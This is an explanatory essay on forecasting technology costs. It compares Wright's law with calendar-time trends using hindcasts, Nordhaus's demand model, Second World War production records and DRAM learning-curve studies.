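Faster-improving technologies were also harder to predict. A straight line fitted to the 53 technologies gives a K of about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of decline. For a product improving as fast as the transistor, K would be about 0.40, but Farmer and Lafond measured 0.24 for transistors, which means transistor progress has been unusually steady for such a fast trend.

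Beyond about 11 years, actual progress tended to fall short of the forecasts. The cumulative-output model would predict this if output growth slowed as products matured. But few technologies have records long enough to test this explanation, and a calendar trend that slows for some other reason would look the same.

### Knowing future output barely helped

Lafond and colleagues then tested Wright's law in the same way. In their version, the yearly change in log cost equals −b times the yearly change in log cumulative output, plus a shock. They used both laws to forecast costs for 51 technologies, again estimating each law from five yearly changes. The Wright's law forecasts used the true future output.

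The two laws had nearly identical errors, although knowing future output should have given Wright's law a considerable advantage. If output drives cost, a forecaster who knows output ten years ahead has most of what is needed to predict cost. Even if output has no effect on cost, it provides some information about future prices, because products that become cheaper sell more. When one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. Wright's law did slightly better at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare.

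Their formula for the forecast error explains the result. For Wright's law the variance is

σ² · (τ + (τ²/m) · R), where R = r_f² / (r_p² + σx²).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the part of yearly cost changes that output does not explain. r_p is the average growth of cumulative output over the estimation window, r_f is its average growth over the forecast period, and σx is the standard deviation of its growth within the estimation window. If cumulative output always grows at the same rate, σx is zero, R is 1 and the formula is the same as for the random walk.

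Erratic growth lowers R. A regression estimates b, the effect of output, by comparing years when cumulative output grew quickly with years when it grew slowly, and the estimate is more precise when those years differ more. If growth in cumulative output varied by as much as its average, R would be one half, and the bracket for a ten-year forecast from five yearly changes would fall from 30 to 20. Erratic growth also helps if Wright's law is true, because the calendar-time model treats every swing in output as unexplained noise in cost, so its yearly scatter should rise to √(σ² + b²·σx²).

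For transistors, R is 0.96. If Wright's law were exactly right, the yearly scatter would be about 0.249 for the calendar-time model and 0.226 for the cumulative-output model. For ten-year forecasts estimated from five yearly changes, the standard deviations of the errors would be about 1.36 and 1.22, respectively. So even if output were the only cause of falling transistor costs and the forecaster knew future output perfectly, using output instead of calendar time would shrink the errors by only about a tenth. The possible improvement was smaller for most of the 51 products, more than half of which had a σx of 0.012 or lower.

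Cumulative output is this smooth because its growth in any year is roughly a weighted average of the growth of yearly output over all past years. The latest year has a weight of 1 − e^(−g), where g is the average growth rate of yearly output, and each earlier year has e^(−g) times the weight of the year after it. The latest year's weight is about 44% for transistors and less than 1% for milk. If yearly shocks to output are independent, the squared weights add up to tanh(g/2), so the variance of cumulative output's growth is tanh(g/2) times the variance of yearly output's growth.

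For transistors this predicts a σx of 0.084, well below the measured 0.122. One likely reason is that good and bad years for chip sales come in runs, so averaging cancels them less than it would cancel independent shocks.

The two laws were most likely to give different results for the nine of the 51 products that had a σx above 0.1. The table compares the yearly cost changes that each model leaves unexplained over the whole record.

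| Product | Scatter, calendar-time model | Scatter, cumulative-output model |
|---|---|---|
| Titanium sponge | 0.099 | 0.075 |
| Transistors | 0.240 | 0.226 |
| Solar panels | 0.153 | 0.145 |
| Magnesium | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| DRAM | 0.383 | 0.380 |
| Wind turbines | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Laser diodes | 0.202 | 0.227 |
| Polystyrene | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Hard disk drives | 0.314 | 0.364 |

Cumulative output fits the data better for five products, and time fits better for four. Titanium is the clearest case for output, and hard disks are the clearest case for time. These are fits to past data, not forecasts, and some of the records are short (12 years for laser diodes). But if Wright's law held everywhere, cumulative output should have been the better fit consistently for products with erratic output, and it wasn't.

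### Alberth's opposite result

In an earlier test, *Forecasting technology costs via the experience curve*, Alberth (2008) reported that forecasts based on cumulative capacity were "vastly superior" to forecasts based on time.

Alberth's working paper on the same question, *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve*, describes how the experience-curve forecasts worked. He used 12 technologies, including the Ford Model T, solar panels, DRAM, gas turbines and Brazilian ethanol. He fitted an experience curve to the first two data points, forecast the cost after one to six further doublings of cumulative output, then added another data point and repeated. One doubling typically took two to six years. Each forecast was for a given cumulative output, regardless of the year the industry reached it.

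On a logarithmic scale, the errors in forecasts one doubling ahead were symmetrical and centred on zero. But when Alberth used the curves to estimate how much extra buyers would have to spend on Brazilian ethanol before it became as cheap as petrol, the forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of ten until buyers had already spent about 70% of the total.

Young products probably explain part of the gap between Alberth's result and the later ties. Cumulative output doubles very quickly at first and then more slowly, even if yearly output keeps growing at the same rate. A calendar trend fitted to the first years would therefore predict that costs keep falling at the early pace, while an experience curve would predict a slower fall as doublings take longer. The sample is also small, and only five of the 12 technologies had enough data for forecasts six doublings ahead.

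Lafond and colleagues removed much of this early phase by assuming that output had grown steadily before the records began. If a product's yearly output grows by 10% and its cumulative output is counted from zero at the start of the records, the cumulative total grows by 110% in the second year and 58% in the third. With the correction, it grows by 10% every year, and the two laws become almost impossible to tell apart. The correction is clearly right for milk, which farmers had produced for centuries before the data begin. It is more debatable for a product whose records start close to when it was first made, but there too it makes the two laws harder to tell apart.

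### Which products get into the database

Most of the data in the larger tests came from the Performance Curve Database at the Santa Fe Institute, which Nagy and collaborators compiled largely from published experience curves. Researchers tend to publish such curves for products that sold in growing numbers and became cheaper. A large share of the products are chemicals from a single book by the Boston Consulting Group, the firm that promoted the experience curve. Many of the figures are prices rather than costs.

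Later selection narrowed the range further. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, among them nuclear electricity, crude oil and maize. Lafond and colleagues then removed the electric range because its output hadn't grown, so they couldn't correct for earlier output. They had good reasons for these choices, but Moore's law and Wright's law make different predictions for a product whose output stays flat. If its cost kept falling steadily, that would be evidence against Wright's law.

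Some evidence of this kind exists outside the database. Funk and Magee (2015), cited by Lafond and colleagues, found that technologies can improve substantially with almost no commercial production. This is evidence against production being a necessary cause of progress, and it fits progress through research at least as well as progress through the passage of time alone.

### Newer tests and the missing output forecast

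The hindcasts used actual figures for later cumulative production, which a forecaster has to predict. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for forecasting how widely people will adopt a technology, with a known margin of error. Its 90% range for the electricity that solar power will supply in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 16. If cumulative production of solar panels were uncertain by the same factor, the learning exponent of 0.38 that Lafond and colleagues estimated would turn this into a factor of nearly three in cost. A forecaster using Wright's law has to add this uncertainty to the errors in the hindcasts.

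*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tests whether extra information about products improves forecasts of when a technology's frontier will advance. The baseline used four predictors drawn from the frontier's history. Adding 20 indicators of the population of products lowered accuracy in most of the 19 test years from 2005 to 2023. This resembles the result for Nordhaus's formula, where an additional predictor improved the fit to past data but made the forecasts worse, although the paper does not test Wright's law.

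The hindcasts support forecasting from calendar time as long as output keeps growing as before. Such forecasts also have error bars, which Farmer and Lafond tested on thousands of cases. Nagy and colleagues suspect that a longer record would favour Wright's law, because information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods. This faster improvement would support Wright's law only if output growth had also sped up.

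The tie is much weaker evidence about causes, because both models predict it when output grows steadily. A tie in the pooled data also doesn't mean that time and output matter equally, since costs could follow output in titanium and something else in hard disks. Evidence about causes has to come from cases where output growth sped up or slowed down for reasons unrelated to cost.

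## Wartime production: separating time from output

During the Second World War, American factories raised their output of weapons far faster than any ordinary market would have required, and many cut back again before the war ended. Because the reasons were mostly military, the war serves as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes one suspected cause, in this case output, while leaving the others roughly unchanged. Economists have used wartime records to estimate how much of the fall in costs came from output and how much would have happened anyway.

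Peacetime sales records, however long, are a poor substitute for wartime production data for two reasons. First, time and cumulative output are collinear, so their effects on cost are hard to separate. Second, people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, so falling costs raise output even if higher output doesn't lower costs. A chart of cost against cumulative output mixes the effect of output on cost with the effect of cost on output.

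### Nordhaus's two equations

To work out what such a chart measures, Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, wrote one equation for cost and one for demand. Suppose yearly output grows at a constant rate, so that cumulative output grows at the same rate r. Cost then falls each year at the logarithmic rate

m = h + b·r.

Here b is the true learning exponent, and h is the part of the decline that would happen however much the industry produced. Nordhaus includes research, new inventions, ideas from other industries and economies of scale in h. The equation reduces to Wright's law when h is zero and to Moore's law when b is zero.

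Prices follow costs in the model, so they also fall at rate m. Buyers respond by raising their purchases at the rate

r = ε·m + z.

The elasticity ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Lower-case z, which is unrelated to cumulative output Z, is the growth in sales that rising incomes and population would cause at constant prices.

Substituting the demand equation into the cost equation gives m = h + b·(ε·m + z), and solving for m and then r gives

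m = (h + b·z) / (1 − ε·b) and r = (ε·h + z) / (1 − ε·b).

Someone who plots cost against cumulative output measures the ratio of the two rates. The denominators cancel, which leaves

measured exponent = (h + b·z) / (ε·h + z).

The true exponent b is in there, but so are three other unknowns. Subtracting b shows the size of the error:

measured exponent − b = h·(1 − ε·b) / (ε·h + z).

The chart measures learning correctly only if h is zero, meaning that nothing except learning lowers costs. If h is positive, the measured exponent is too high whenever ε·b is less than 1. The text of Nordhaus's working paper reverses this condition, giving ε·b greater than 1, but the paper's equation and both its numerical examples require ε·b to be less than 1. With a true exponent of 0.25, ε·b is less than 1 for any elasticity below 4. The error is normally upward, because if ε·b reached 1, the model would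 have no steady growth rate, as every price cut would raise output enough to cause another cut at least as large.

Nordhaus gives an example in which the price elasticity of demand is 1, sales grow by 0.04 a year at constant prices, and costs fall by 0.01 a year for reasons unrelated to output. The true learning exponent is zero, but the measured exponent is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04), or 0.2, so the product seems to get 13% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative output. If the true exponent is 0.25, the measured one is 0.4, and a learning rate of 16% appears to be 24%.

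Thompson reached a similar conclusion by simulation. He generated costs that depended only on time and random shocks, let buyers respond to prices, and still found an apparent effect of cumulative output.

### Three explanations for one transistor record

In the transistor record, cost fell at a rate m of 0.498 a year and output grew at a rate r of 0.582 a year. With an elasticity of 1, the demand equation gives z = 0.582 − 0.498 = 0.084. This value is reasonable because price cuts leave total spending unchanged at that elasticity, so z should equal the industry's revenue growth, which was about 0.09 a year after inflation.

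The cost equation then requires only that h + 0.582·b = 0.498. Many pairs of h and b meet this condition, and they all give the same measured exponent. The last column of the table shows how far cost would fall under three of these pairs if output stayed constant for ten years. Cumulative output would grow 6.82-fold in that time, and cost would fall by a factor of e^(10h) · 6.82^b.

| Explanation | h | b | Measured exponent | Cost fall over ten years of frozen output |
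|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 0.498 | 0 | 0.856 | about 145-fold |
| Mixture | 0.265 | 0.4 | 0.856 | about 30-fold |
| Output only | 0 | 0.856 | 0.856 | about 5-fold |

Better information about customers wouldn't help to choose between the rows, because a different elasticity would change z but still leave only a single equation relating h and b.

A change in output growth that leaves h unchanged would help distinguish the three cases. If growth in cumulative output, r, halved to 0.291, the yearly decline in cost, m, would stay at 0.498 in the time-only case but slow to 0.381 in the mixture and 0.249 in the output-only case. The change in m divided by the change in r gives b.

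### Nordhaus's tests on US data

Nordhaus also showed that the usual regressions perform badly on real data. One test used productivity in the US non-farm business sector from 1948 to 2007. Nordhaus built a cumulative output series going back to 1800, using government figures from 1929 onward and assuming that output grew 3.9% a year before then.

When Nordhaus used only time to explain productivity, estimated growth was 0.0105 a year. Using only cumulative output gave a learning exponent of 0.278, which is in the normal range. Including both raised the exponent to 2.149, which, taken literally, means that costs fall by 77% with each doubling of cumulative output. The time trend must then be strongly negative to fit the data, with productivity falling by about 7% a year if cumulative output stays constant.

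The stated margin of error on the 2.149 estimate was only 0.27, so an ordinary significance test would not have revealed the problem. When a regression includes a time trend, it can estimate the effect of cumulative output only from that output's small departures from steady growth. Fitting any slow bend in the productivity record to those departures takes a very large exponent.

Nordhaus's other test covered 34 industries, from farming to computers, with records starting in 1947 or 1959. It measured progress by how fast each industry's prices fell relative to average hourly earnings. Without a time trend, the exponents ranged from −0.15 to 10.1, with a median of 1.16. Only four were between 0 and 0.5, the range Nordhaus considers plausible. Adding a time trend changed the estimates so much that the correlation between the old and new exponents was 0.009.

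Some of the most extreme values probably come from industries that hardly grew. The measured exponent is roughly m/r, so it becomes very large when r is close to zero and prices still fall relative to wages. This is a problem for Wright's law as a complete explanation of progress in whole industries, but it is weaker evidence about single products, to which the law was first applied.

Mistaking the effect of time for learning can be expensive if planners rely on the measured exponent. If production experience does lower costs, making one more unit today reduces the cost of every later unit, and a planner should subtract those savings from today's cost. For an exponent of 0.2 and a discount rate of 5%, Nordhaus calculates that these savings equal 39% to 51% of today's cost. If the cost decline came from time instead, the savings don't exist and the planner has underestimated the cost by that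 amount.

### What the war changed

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used wartime production to get around both problems. They argue that wartime orders depended mainly on military need, so the elasticity ε was close to zero, and that output was so uneven that cumulative output no longer tracked calendar time.

Both conditions are necessary. With ε at zero, the measured exponent in Nordhaus's model becomes b + h/z, which is still too high. In the example with no true learning, it would be 0.25, even higher than before. Ending reverse causation makes it safe to estimate the cost equation by itself, but separating h from b in that equation also requires output growth to vary.

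The growth was unusual. The US Army had about 190,000 men when war broke out in Europe in September 1939 and more than 1.4 million by the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. Production then levelled off in 1943 and 1944 and fell in 1945.

Price also lost much of its influence over orders. In 1940 it was one of 12 official criteria for placing contracts. The War Production Board's list of March 1942 had only three: fast delivery, saving the best facilities for the hardest jobs, and choosing firms that needed the least new equipment. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

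Cost still mattered in some cases. The government could favour the cheaper of two similar aircraft, and a firm that performed well could expect more orders. But many contracts reimbursed a firm's costs, so it gained little by reducing them. The war therefore removed most of the effect of price on total demand, but less of the effect of a plant's performance on its own orders.

### Three sets of wartime records

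Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three datasets, because no single source had detailed costs for many products over many months.

The most detailed dataset has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit. Of these, 124 cover aircraft, usually one model at one plant per series, and five each cover a type of ship. The other 23 come from the Ford Motor Company's archives and cover products including jeeps, trucks and tank engines.

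Another dataset gives the full unit cost of 523 military products, from ammunition to ships. Greenwald found the costs in a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives. The handbook lists only an early and a late cost for each product, at most three years apart, but covers a much broader range of goods than the labour records.

The last dataset consists of monthly price indices for contracts placed by the War Department and its branches from January 1942 to August 1945. The indices are based on items that made up about half the value of the department's purchases.

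Ford's M-20 armoured car shows why the wartime pattern is useful. Production began in May 1943 and peaked at about 400 a month that September. It dropped sharply by spring 1944 and never returned to the peak. Labour hours per car nevertheless kept falling and formed a nearly straight line when plotted against cumulative output on logarithmic scales.

The continued fall is evidence against economies of scale as the main cause, since hours per car should have risen when monthly output dropped. It doesn't rule out time as the cause, but the straight line is better evidence against that. September 1943 was the fifth month of production, and its output was at least a fifth of all the M-20s made so far. Ford had made 3,773 by June 1945, an average of about 145 a month, so an average month's output was only about 4% of the final total. If hours had fallen at a constant monthly rate, the line would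 have become much steeper as the percentage growth in cumulative output slowed. For this vehicle, cumulative output describes the record better than time does.

### Time and output in the same regression

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer then estimated the two effects together. For the monthly series, their equation was

change in ln C = −h − b · (change in ln Z).

The equation includes the constant h, which the yearly transistor estimates left out. For the 523 products with only two recorded costs, it uses the change between the two dates and multiplies h by the number of months between them.

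| | Labour hours | Product costs | Contract prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series in the regression | 152 | 523 | 7 |
| Exponent b without a time trend | 0.253 | 0.098 | 0.189 |
| Exponent b with a time trend | 0.217 | 0.055 | 0.106 |
| Standard error of b | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.045 |
| Time trend h, per month | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Standard error of h | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Share of cost decline due to time | 33% | 60% | 54% |
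| Correlation between time and ln Z | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.86 |

In the labour records, cumulative output grew by 20.1% a month on the logarithmic scale. Multiplying this by the exponent of 0.217 attributes a 4.4% monthly decline in hours to output. The time trend adds 2.2%, for a total of 6.6%, so time accounts for a third of the decline. In the other two datasets, time accounts for somewhat more than half. The published article, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that output and time mattered "in roughly similar proportions".

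Adding a time trend lowers the exponent in all three datasets, as Nordhaus's model predicts, but none of the changes is close in size to the jump from 0.278 to 2.149. Time and cumulative output are still highly correlated in the labour and contract data, though less so than in a well-known study of the chemical industry, where all such correlations exceeded 0.9. Current monthly output had almost no further effect once the regression included time and cumulative output.

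The evidence is strongest for labour hours and product costs. In the contract data, neither experience nor time has a statistically significant effect when both are in the regression. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer also left out the Quartermaster service, which bought common goods such as clothing, because its record looked nothing like the others. Its prices rose during the war, so the exclusion removed a case in which experience and time together failed to reduce prices.

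### How firm is the even split?

The finding that output lowers cost is firmer than the estimates of how much it does so. *Online Appendix for "Can stimulating demand drive costs down?"* (2021) reports many alternative estimates, and the share of the cost decline attributed to time varies considerably among them.

For labour hours, using the previous month's cumulative output instead of the current month's lowers the exponent to 0.109 and raises the time trend to 0.036 a month, or about 55% of the decline. A regression on the levels of hours and output, instead of their monthly changes, gives a time trend of 0.004, or about 6% of the decline. If that regression also allows one month's error to carry over into the next, the time trend reverses, implying that hours would have risen without output growth. The estimated effect of output is less sensitive to these choices, with the exponent staying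 between about 0.1 and 0.35.

The results from the contract data are less robust. When the model allows each branch of the War Department its own time trend, the estimated effect of output is close to zero (0.004 in the wrong direction, with a standard error of 0.083).

The results also depend on how much experience firms had before the war, which nobody recorded for most products. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer estimated it by category. American firms built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and about 300,000 during it, so they credited each model with prior experience equal to about a fifth of its wartime production. They used about twice wartime production for trucks and about 1% for tanks. They judge that no plausible change in these figures would raise the share due to time above about 70%.

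Firms may also lose experience over time, in which case old production should count for less than recent production. The labour records fit best when 9% of accumulated experience disappears each month, which leaves about a third of it after a year. Allowing for this loss raises the share due to time from 33% to 46%.

Products varied widely around these averages. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer ran separate regressions for the 118 labour series with at least ten observations. Adding a time trend changed most exponents only moderately, but the correlation between the estimates with and without it was 0.37, which is far higher than Nordhaus's 0.009 but still not close agreement. An older study of wartime shipbuilding found that the pace of improvement differed more between shipyards than between types of ship in the same yard, which suggests that management mattered.

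An even split also wouldn't apply to a product whose output grew at a different rate. Output contributes b·r, so its contribution shrinks when output growth slows, even if b stays the same. The wartime labour estimates amount to a time trend of 0.264 a year and an exponent of 0.217. If cumulative output had grown at the transistor rate of 0.582 a year, it would have contributed only 0.126 a year, and time's share would have been about two thirds instead of one third.

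"Time" in these regressions covers everything that improved production regardless of how many units of a particular product a firm had made. A trend of 0.264 a year is 25 times the productivity trend that Nordhaus found for the US economy after the war, so it can't be the ordinary pace of progress. New machinery probably accounts for part of it. In a study of new manufacturing plants cited by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, the effect of calendar time disappeared or reversed once the regression accounted for the age of the equipment.

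Research may also have lowered costs. Federal military research grew very quickly during the war, but Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer had no monthly research figures for individual products. If research lowered costs and grew along with both time and output, their estimates of h and b would include its effects. They think this is a minor problem because military research mostly aimed at better weapons rather than cheaper ones. Even so, the wartime estimates can't test a research-effort model.

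### The B-17 and the limits of capacity

Mishina found a different pattern in Boeing's production of the B-17 heavy bomber in Seattle. Productivity stopped growing when the plant scaled production down, although cumulative output kept rising. Mishina therefore rejected cumulative output as the cause of productivity growth. In the M-20 record, however, labour hours kept falling after production peaked, and Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer report that Mishina's result doesn't hold across their data.

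According to the case study in the 2024 version of *Learning by Necessity*, output per hour of labour at the Seattle plant rose by 240% between Pearl Harbor and the end of the war, while capital per worker rose by only 60%. The workers were less skilled than before, because many experienced craftsmen left to enlist or became supervisors, and their replacements often stayed for only a year or two.

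Boeing closed the central stockroom for finished parts and kept only eight to ten days' supply in small bins near the workers. It also divided the assembly area into many small sections, so that more people could work on an aircraft without getting in each other's way. Mishina called these improvements "learning by stretching" because Boeing made them when the plant had to meet record orders.

*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) tested a similar idea on the whole American aircraft industry. Its data cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, with monthly figures on labour hours and the use of each shift, and quarterly figures on factory floor space.

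Ilzetzki first showed that reverse causation was a problem even in wartime. Production lines with more cumulative output had already been more productive over the preceding twelve months. The armed forces sent orders to plants they expected to deliver, so part of the usual learning curve came from good plants getting more work. The same problem could affect the 152 labour series, because most of them describe aircraft at individual plants. The direction of the error is uncertain because officials also tried to send work to areas with spare labour, where plants may have been less productive.

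To avoid the problem, Ilzetzki needed changes in demand that were unrelated to any particular plant. He therefore predicted each production line's output from the national output of the same broad type of aircraft, such as bombers or fighters, on all other lines. If the air force needed more bombers because of events in Europe, most bomber plants would get more orders, whatever their own performance. The method fails if the armed forces chose bombers over fighters because they expected bomber plants to improve faster, but official documents from the time give combat needs as the reason.

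A 1% increase in demand raised output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year. Productivity measured against both labour and capital rose by a similar amount, so new floor space alone doesn't explain the gain. This is strong evidence that higher demand causes higher productivity. But the third of a percent is a response to current orders, so it isn't an estimate of Wright's exponent, which is also one third.

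The gains were larger in plants already working close to their limits. Ilzetzki compared plants that used their equipment for more hours of the day at the start of the war with plants that used it less. After the same increase in demand, the busier plants gained 60% more in output per hour and about twice as much in overall productivity. They were more likely to adopt assembly-line methods, sent more work to outside suppliers and were better at limiting absence. A firm with no spare capacity can't meet a new order by running its machines longer, so it has to find a better method.

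Once Ilzetzki accounted for current output, the effect of cumulative output faded quickly. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer instead found that cumulative output was important and current output negligible. Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Ilzetzki's regressions also included output in each of the previous six months, which removes much of the variation in cumulative output, and national demand predicts a plant's current output better than it predicts the plant's cumulative output. Ilzetzki accepts that the result is also consistent with firms learning from production and quickly forgetting what they learned.

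The two explanations would give different forecasts for an industry whose output stopped growing. Under Wright's law, costs would keep falling, but more and more slowly, as cumulative output rose. If pressure on capacity drives improvement, progress from this source could end as soon as firms had enough capacity for the new level of output.

### Aircraft factories and chip factories

Wartime manufacturers mostly made fixed designs in large numbers. Boeing had built only 134 of its eventual 6,981 B-17s when it settled on the basic design, and later versions changed little. The cost of a transistor, by contrast, fell largely because new designs packed more transistors onto the same amount of silicon. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer warn that the wartime reliance on fixed designs limits how far their results apply to products that go through successive designs.

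Aircraft makers also had an unusual opportunity to catch up with another industry. Before the war they built aircraft almost by hand, while car makers had used mass production for decades. Much of the wartime gain came from adopting the car industry's methods and sometimes bringing in its managers. Higher demand made the change worthwhile, but the methods already existed. Chipmakers at the frontier can't copy a way to make smaller transistors from another industry, and extra orders can't speed up progress in the same way if it depends on a discovery no one has made yet.

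The wartime records also cover only four years, so they would show almost no effect from a research programme that takes ten years to lower costs, whether or not demand prompted it. The closest counterpart to wartime assembly in the chip industry is a plant that makes the same chip for several years and gradually gets more working copies from each wafer.

Carrying over the exponent from the wartime estimates to transistors gives quite different forecasts from carrying over the even split between time and output. With the labour exponent of 0.217, output would account for about a quarter of the transistor's yearly cost decline. If output were frozen for ten years and everything else continued as before, costs would still fall about 60-fold. With the product-cost exponent of 0.055, output would account for about 6% of the decline, and costs would fall about 120-fold under the same freeze. An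 even split requires an exponent of about 0.43, and costs would then fall only about 27-fold. Carrying over the exponent seems better because the even split depends on how fast wartime output grew, but an exponent for assembling bombers may have little to do with one for making chips.

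## Memory chips: learning within and between generations

Memory chips let us examine production experience and new designs separately. DRAM comes in generations, each holding four times as many bits as the one before. The 4K chip of the mid-1970s stored about 4,000 bits, and the 16M chip of the early 1990s about 16 million. A plant makes much the same chip for several years, then starts again with a new design and finer circuit lines. To explain the whole trend, production experience must lower costs within each generation and also account for the step to the next.

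### How a chip plant learns

Processing a wafer costs about the same whether or not the chips on it work. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that as many as 90% of chips can be faulty early in a generation, and that this share can fall below 10% with experience. Engineers trace the faults to causes such as dust or a misaligned pattern and adjust the process for later batches. Irwin and Klenow cite an OECD estimate that yield, the share of chips that work, accounted for roughly 80% of the cost of making a 64K chip in 1982.

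Suppose a processed wafer costs $1,000 and holds 200 chips, both for the 64K generation and for the 256K generation that followed it.

| Chip and yield | Working chips per wafer | Cost per working chip | Cost per kilobit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64K at 10% | 20 | $50.00 | 78 cents |
| 64K at 90% | 180 | $5.56 | 8.7 cents |
| 256K at 10% | 20 | $50.00 | 20 cents |
| 256K at 90% | 180 | $5.56 | 2.2 cents |

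Within the 64K generation, cost falls ninefold, which takes almost ten doublings of cumulative output at a learning rate of 20%. When the plant switches to the 256K chip, yield drops back to 10%, and a kilobit costs more than twice as much as it did from the mature 64K chip. Once the new chip's yield reaches 90%, a kilobit costs a quarter as much as it did from the mature 64K chip. In this example, yield improves ninefold in each generation but adds nothing to the long-run trend, because the cost difference between the two mature chips comes entirely from fitting four times as many bits on each.

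Yield also cannot exceed 100%, and progress slows as it nears that limit. If fatal faults land on chips at random, with an average of D per chip, the yield is e^(−D). A 10% yield means 2.3 faults per chip. If engineers halve the number of faults four times, the yield rises to 32%, 56%, 75% and then 87%. The cost per working chip falls by 68% at the first halving but only 13% at the fourth. A straight Wright's law line can therefore describe only part of a generation's life. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later analysis of DRAM makers, finds that learning is stronger early in a chip's life.

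*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* concludes that yields rise because engineers deliberately work to improve them, not as an incidental by-product of volume. Production still helps, since engineers need finished wafers to find the faults. If this conclusion is right, a plant that processed the same number of wafers with fewer engineers would improve its yields less, and cumulative output is partly a proxy for research even within one generation of chips.

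### What 32 firms' shipments reveal

For years the chip industry's usual figure was a 28% fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative output. Irwin and Klenow traced this figure through two US government reports to a Morgan Stanley newsletter with price data for 1964 to 1975. Their own data were much better, with quarterly shipments for 32 firms from 1974 to 1992 and the average selling price of each type of chip. The data covered seven generations, from 4K to 16M. Irwin and Klenow treated a later 5-volt version of the 16K chip separately, which gave them eight cases.

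The data included no costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices. They assumed that each firm chooses its output to maximise profit, taking its rivals' output as given. A firm with market share s then has a marginal cost of

price × (1 − s/1.8),

where 1.8 is their assumed elasticity of demand. A firm that is alone in the market has an implied cost of 44% of the price, and a firm with a tenth of the market has one of 94%. This correction matters because each generation starts with one producer and may end up with twenty. As a monopolist's share shrinks to a tenth, the price falls by 53% even if nobody's costs change, and a plain chart of price against output would count that as learning.

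The inferred cost also subtracts the future savings from the experience gained in making each chip, so a firm may sensibly sell its early chips for less than they cost to make.

Irwin and Klenow then defined a firm's experience as

own output + α × (other firms' output in the same country) + γ × (output abroad),

with all output cumulative. If α and γ were zero, firms would learn only from themselves, and if both were one, a rival's chip would teach a firm as much as its own. The estimates averaged 0.28 for α and 0.32 for γ. A firm therefore learned about three times as much from one of its own chips as from a rival's, and the rival's country made little difference.

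Rivals still supplied most of a firm's experience, because there were so many of them. A firm that had made 10 million chips while others made 90 million would have had experience equivalent to about 37 million chips, 27 million of it from other firms. Irwin and Klenow couldn't determine how the knowledge passed between firms. Engineers may have taken it with them when they changed jobs, or firms may have traded it.

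The learning rate averaged 20% across the eight cases and ranged from 10% to 27% in the version that used variables such as exchange rates and computer production to predict the firms' behaviour. A simpler version gave similar results.

As usual, it is hard to separate the effect of output from that of time in these estimates. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend to the simpler version, the average learning rate was still 18%, and they considered the result robust. It mostly is for the five oldest cases, whose learning rates were between 18% and 22%. But the learning rate for the 1M chip dropped from 18% to 1%, with costs falling by 0.093 a quarter on the logarithmic scale regardless of output. For the 4M chip it rose from 19% to 32%, and the time trend implied that costs would increase by 0.155 a quarter if experience stopped growing. These opposite changes look like a result of the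 collinearity that made Nordhaus's regressions so unstable. Records for the older chips cover more of the product's life, including the years when shipments fell, so they probably separate the two effects better.

Inferring costs from prices can also mislead, as a trade dispute showed. Under a 1986 agreement with the United States, the Japanese government encouraged its chipmakers to cut output. This appeared in the estimates as a rise of about 25% in Japanese firms' costs for 64K and 256K chips. Their factories probably didn't become that much worse. More likely, anything that holds prices up can appear as a cost.

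*Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* uses the same kind of quarterly data but accounts for firms making several generations of chips at once. This lowers the estimated learning effects, so the 20% estimate may be somewhat too high. The evidence for learning within a generation is still fairly strong, and better than the evidence from industry-wide prices.

### What carries over to the next generation

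In the 1980s many people in the industry called DRAM a "technology driver", meaning that experience making one memory chip would lower the cost of later chips. Irwin and Klenow tested this by multiplying the previous generation's output by a carry-over weight and adding the result to a firm's experience. A weight of one would mean that making an old chip added as much experience as making a new one.

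| Move | Carry-over weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4K to 16K | 0.362 | 0.098 |
| 16K to its 5-volt version | −0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| 16K to 64K | 0.313 | 0.195 |
| 64K to 256K | 0.000 | 0.0001 |
| 256K to 1M | 0.128 | 0.061 |
| 1M to 4M | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 4M to 16M | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The weight was both large enough to matter and statistically significant only for the moves from 4K to 16K and from 256K to 1M. The estimate for 16K to 64K is large but very uncertain. Irwin and Klenow point out that seven new firms entered the DRAM market with the 64K chip while five left, and that four entered and three left with the 256K chip. New firms could hardly have entered if experience with the previous chip had been essential.

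One explanation is that each chip needs its own fabrication process and photomasks (the stencils for the circuit patterns), so much of what engineers learn applies only to that chip. Irwin and Klenow take this explanation from a study of the Japanese industry. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* reports a related loss when a new process moves, because some of what engineers learned while developing it applies only where they developed it.

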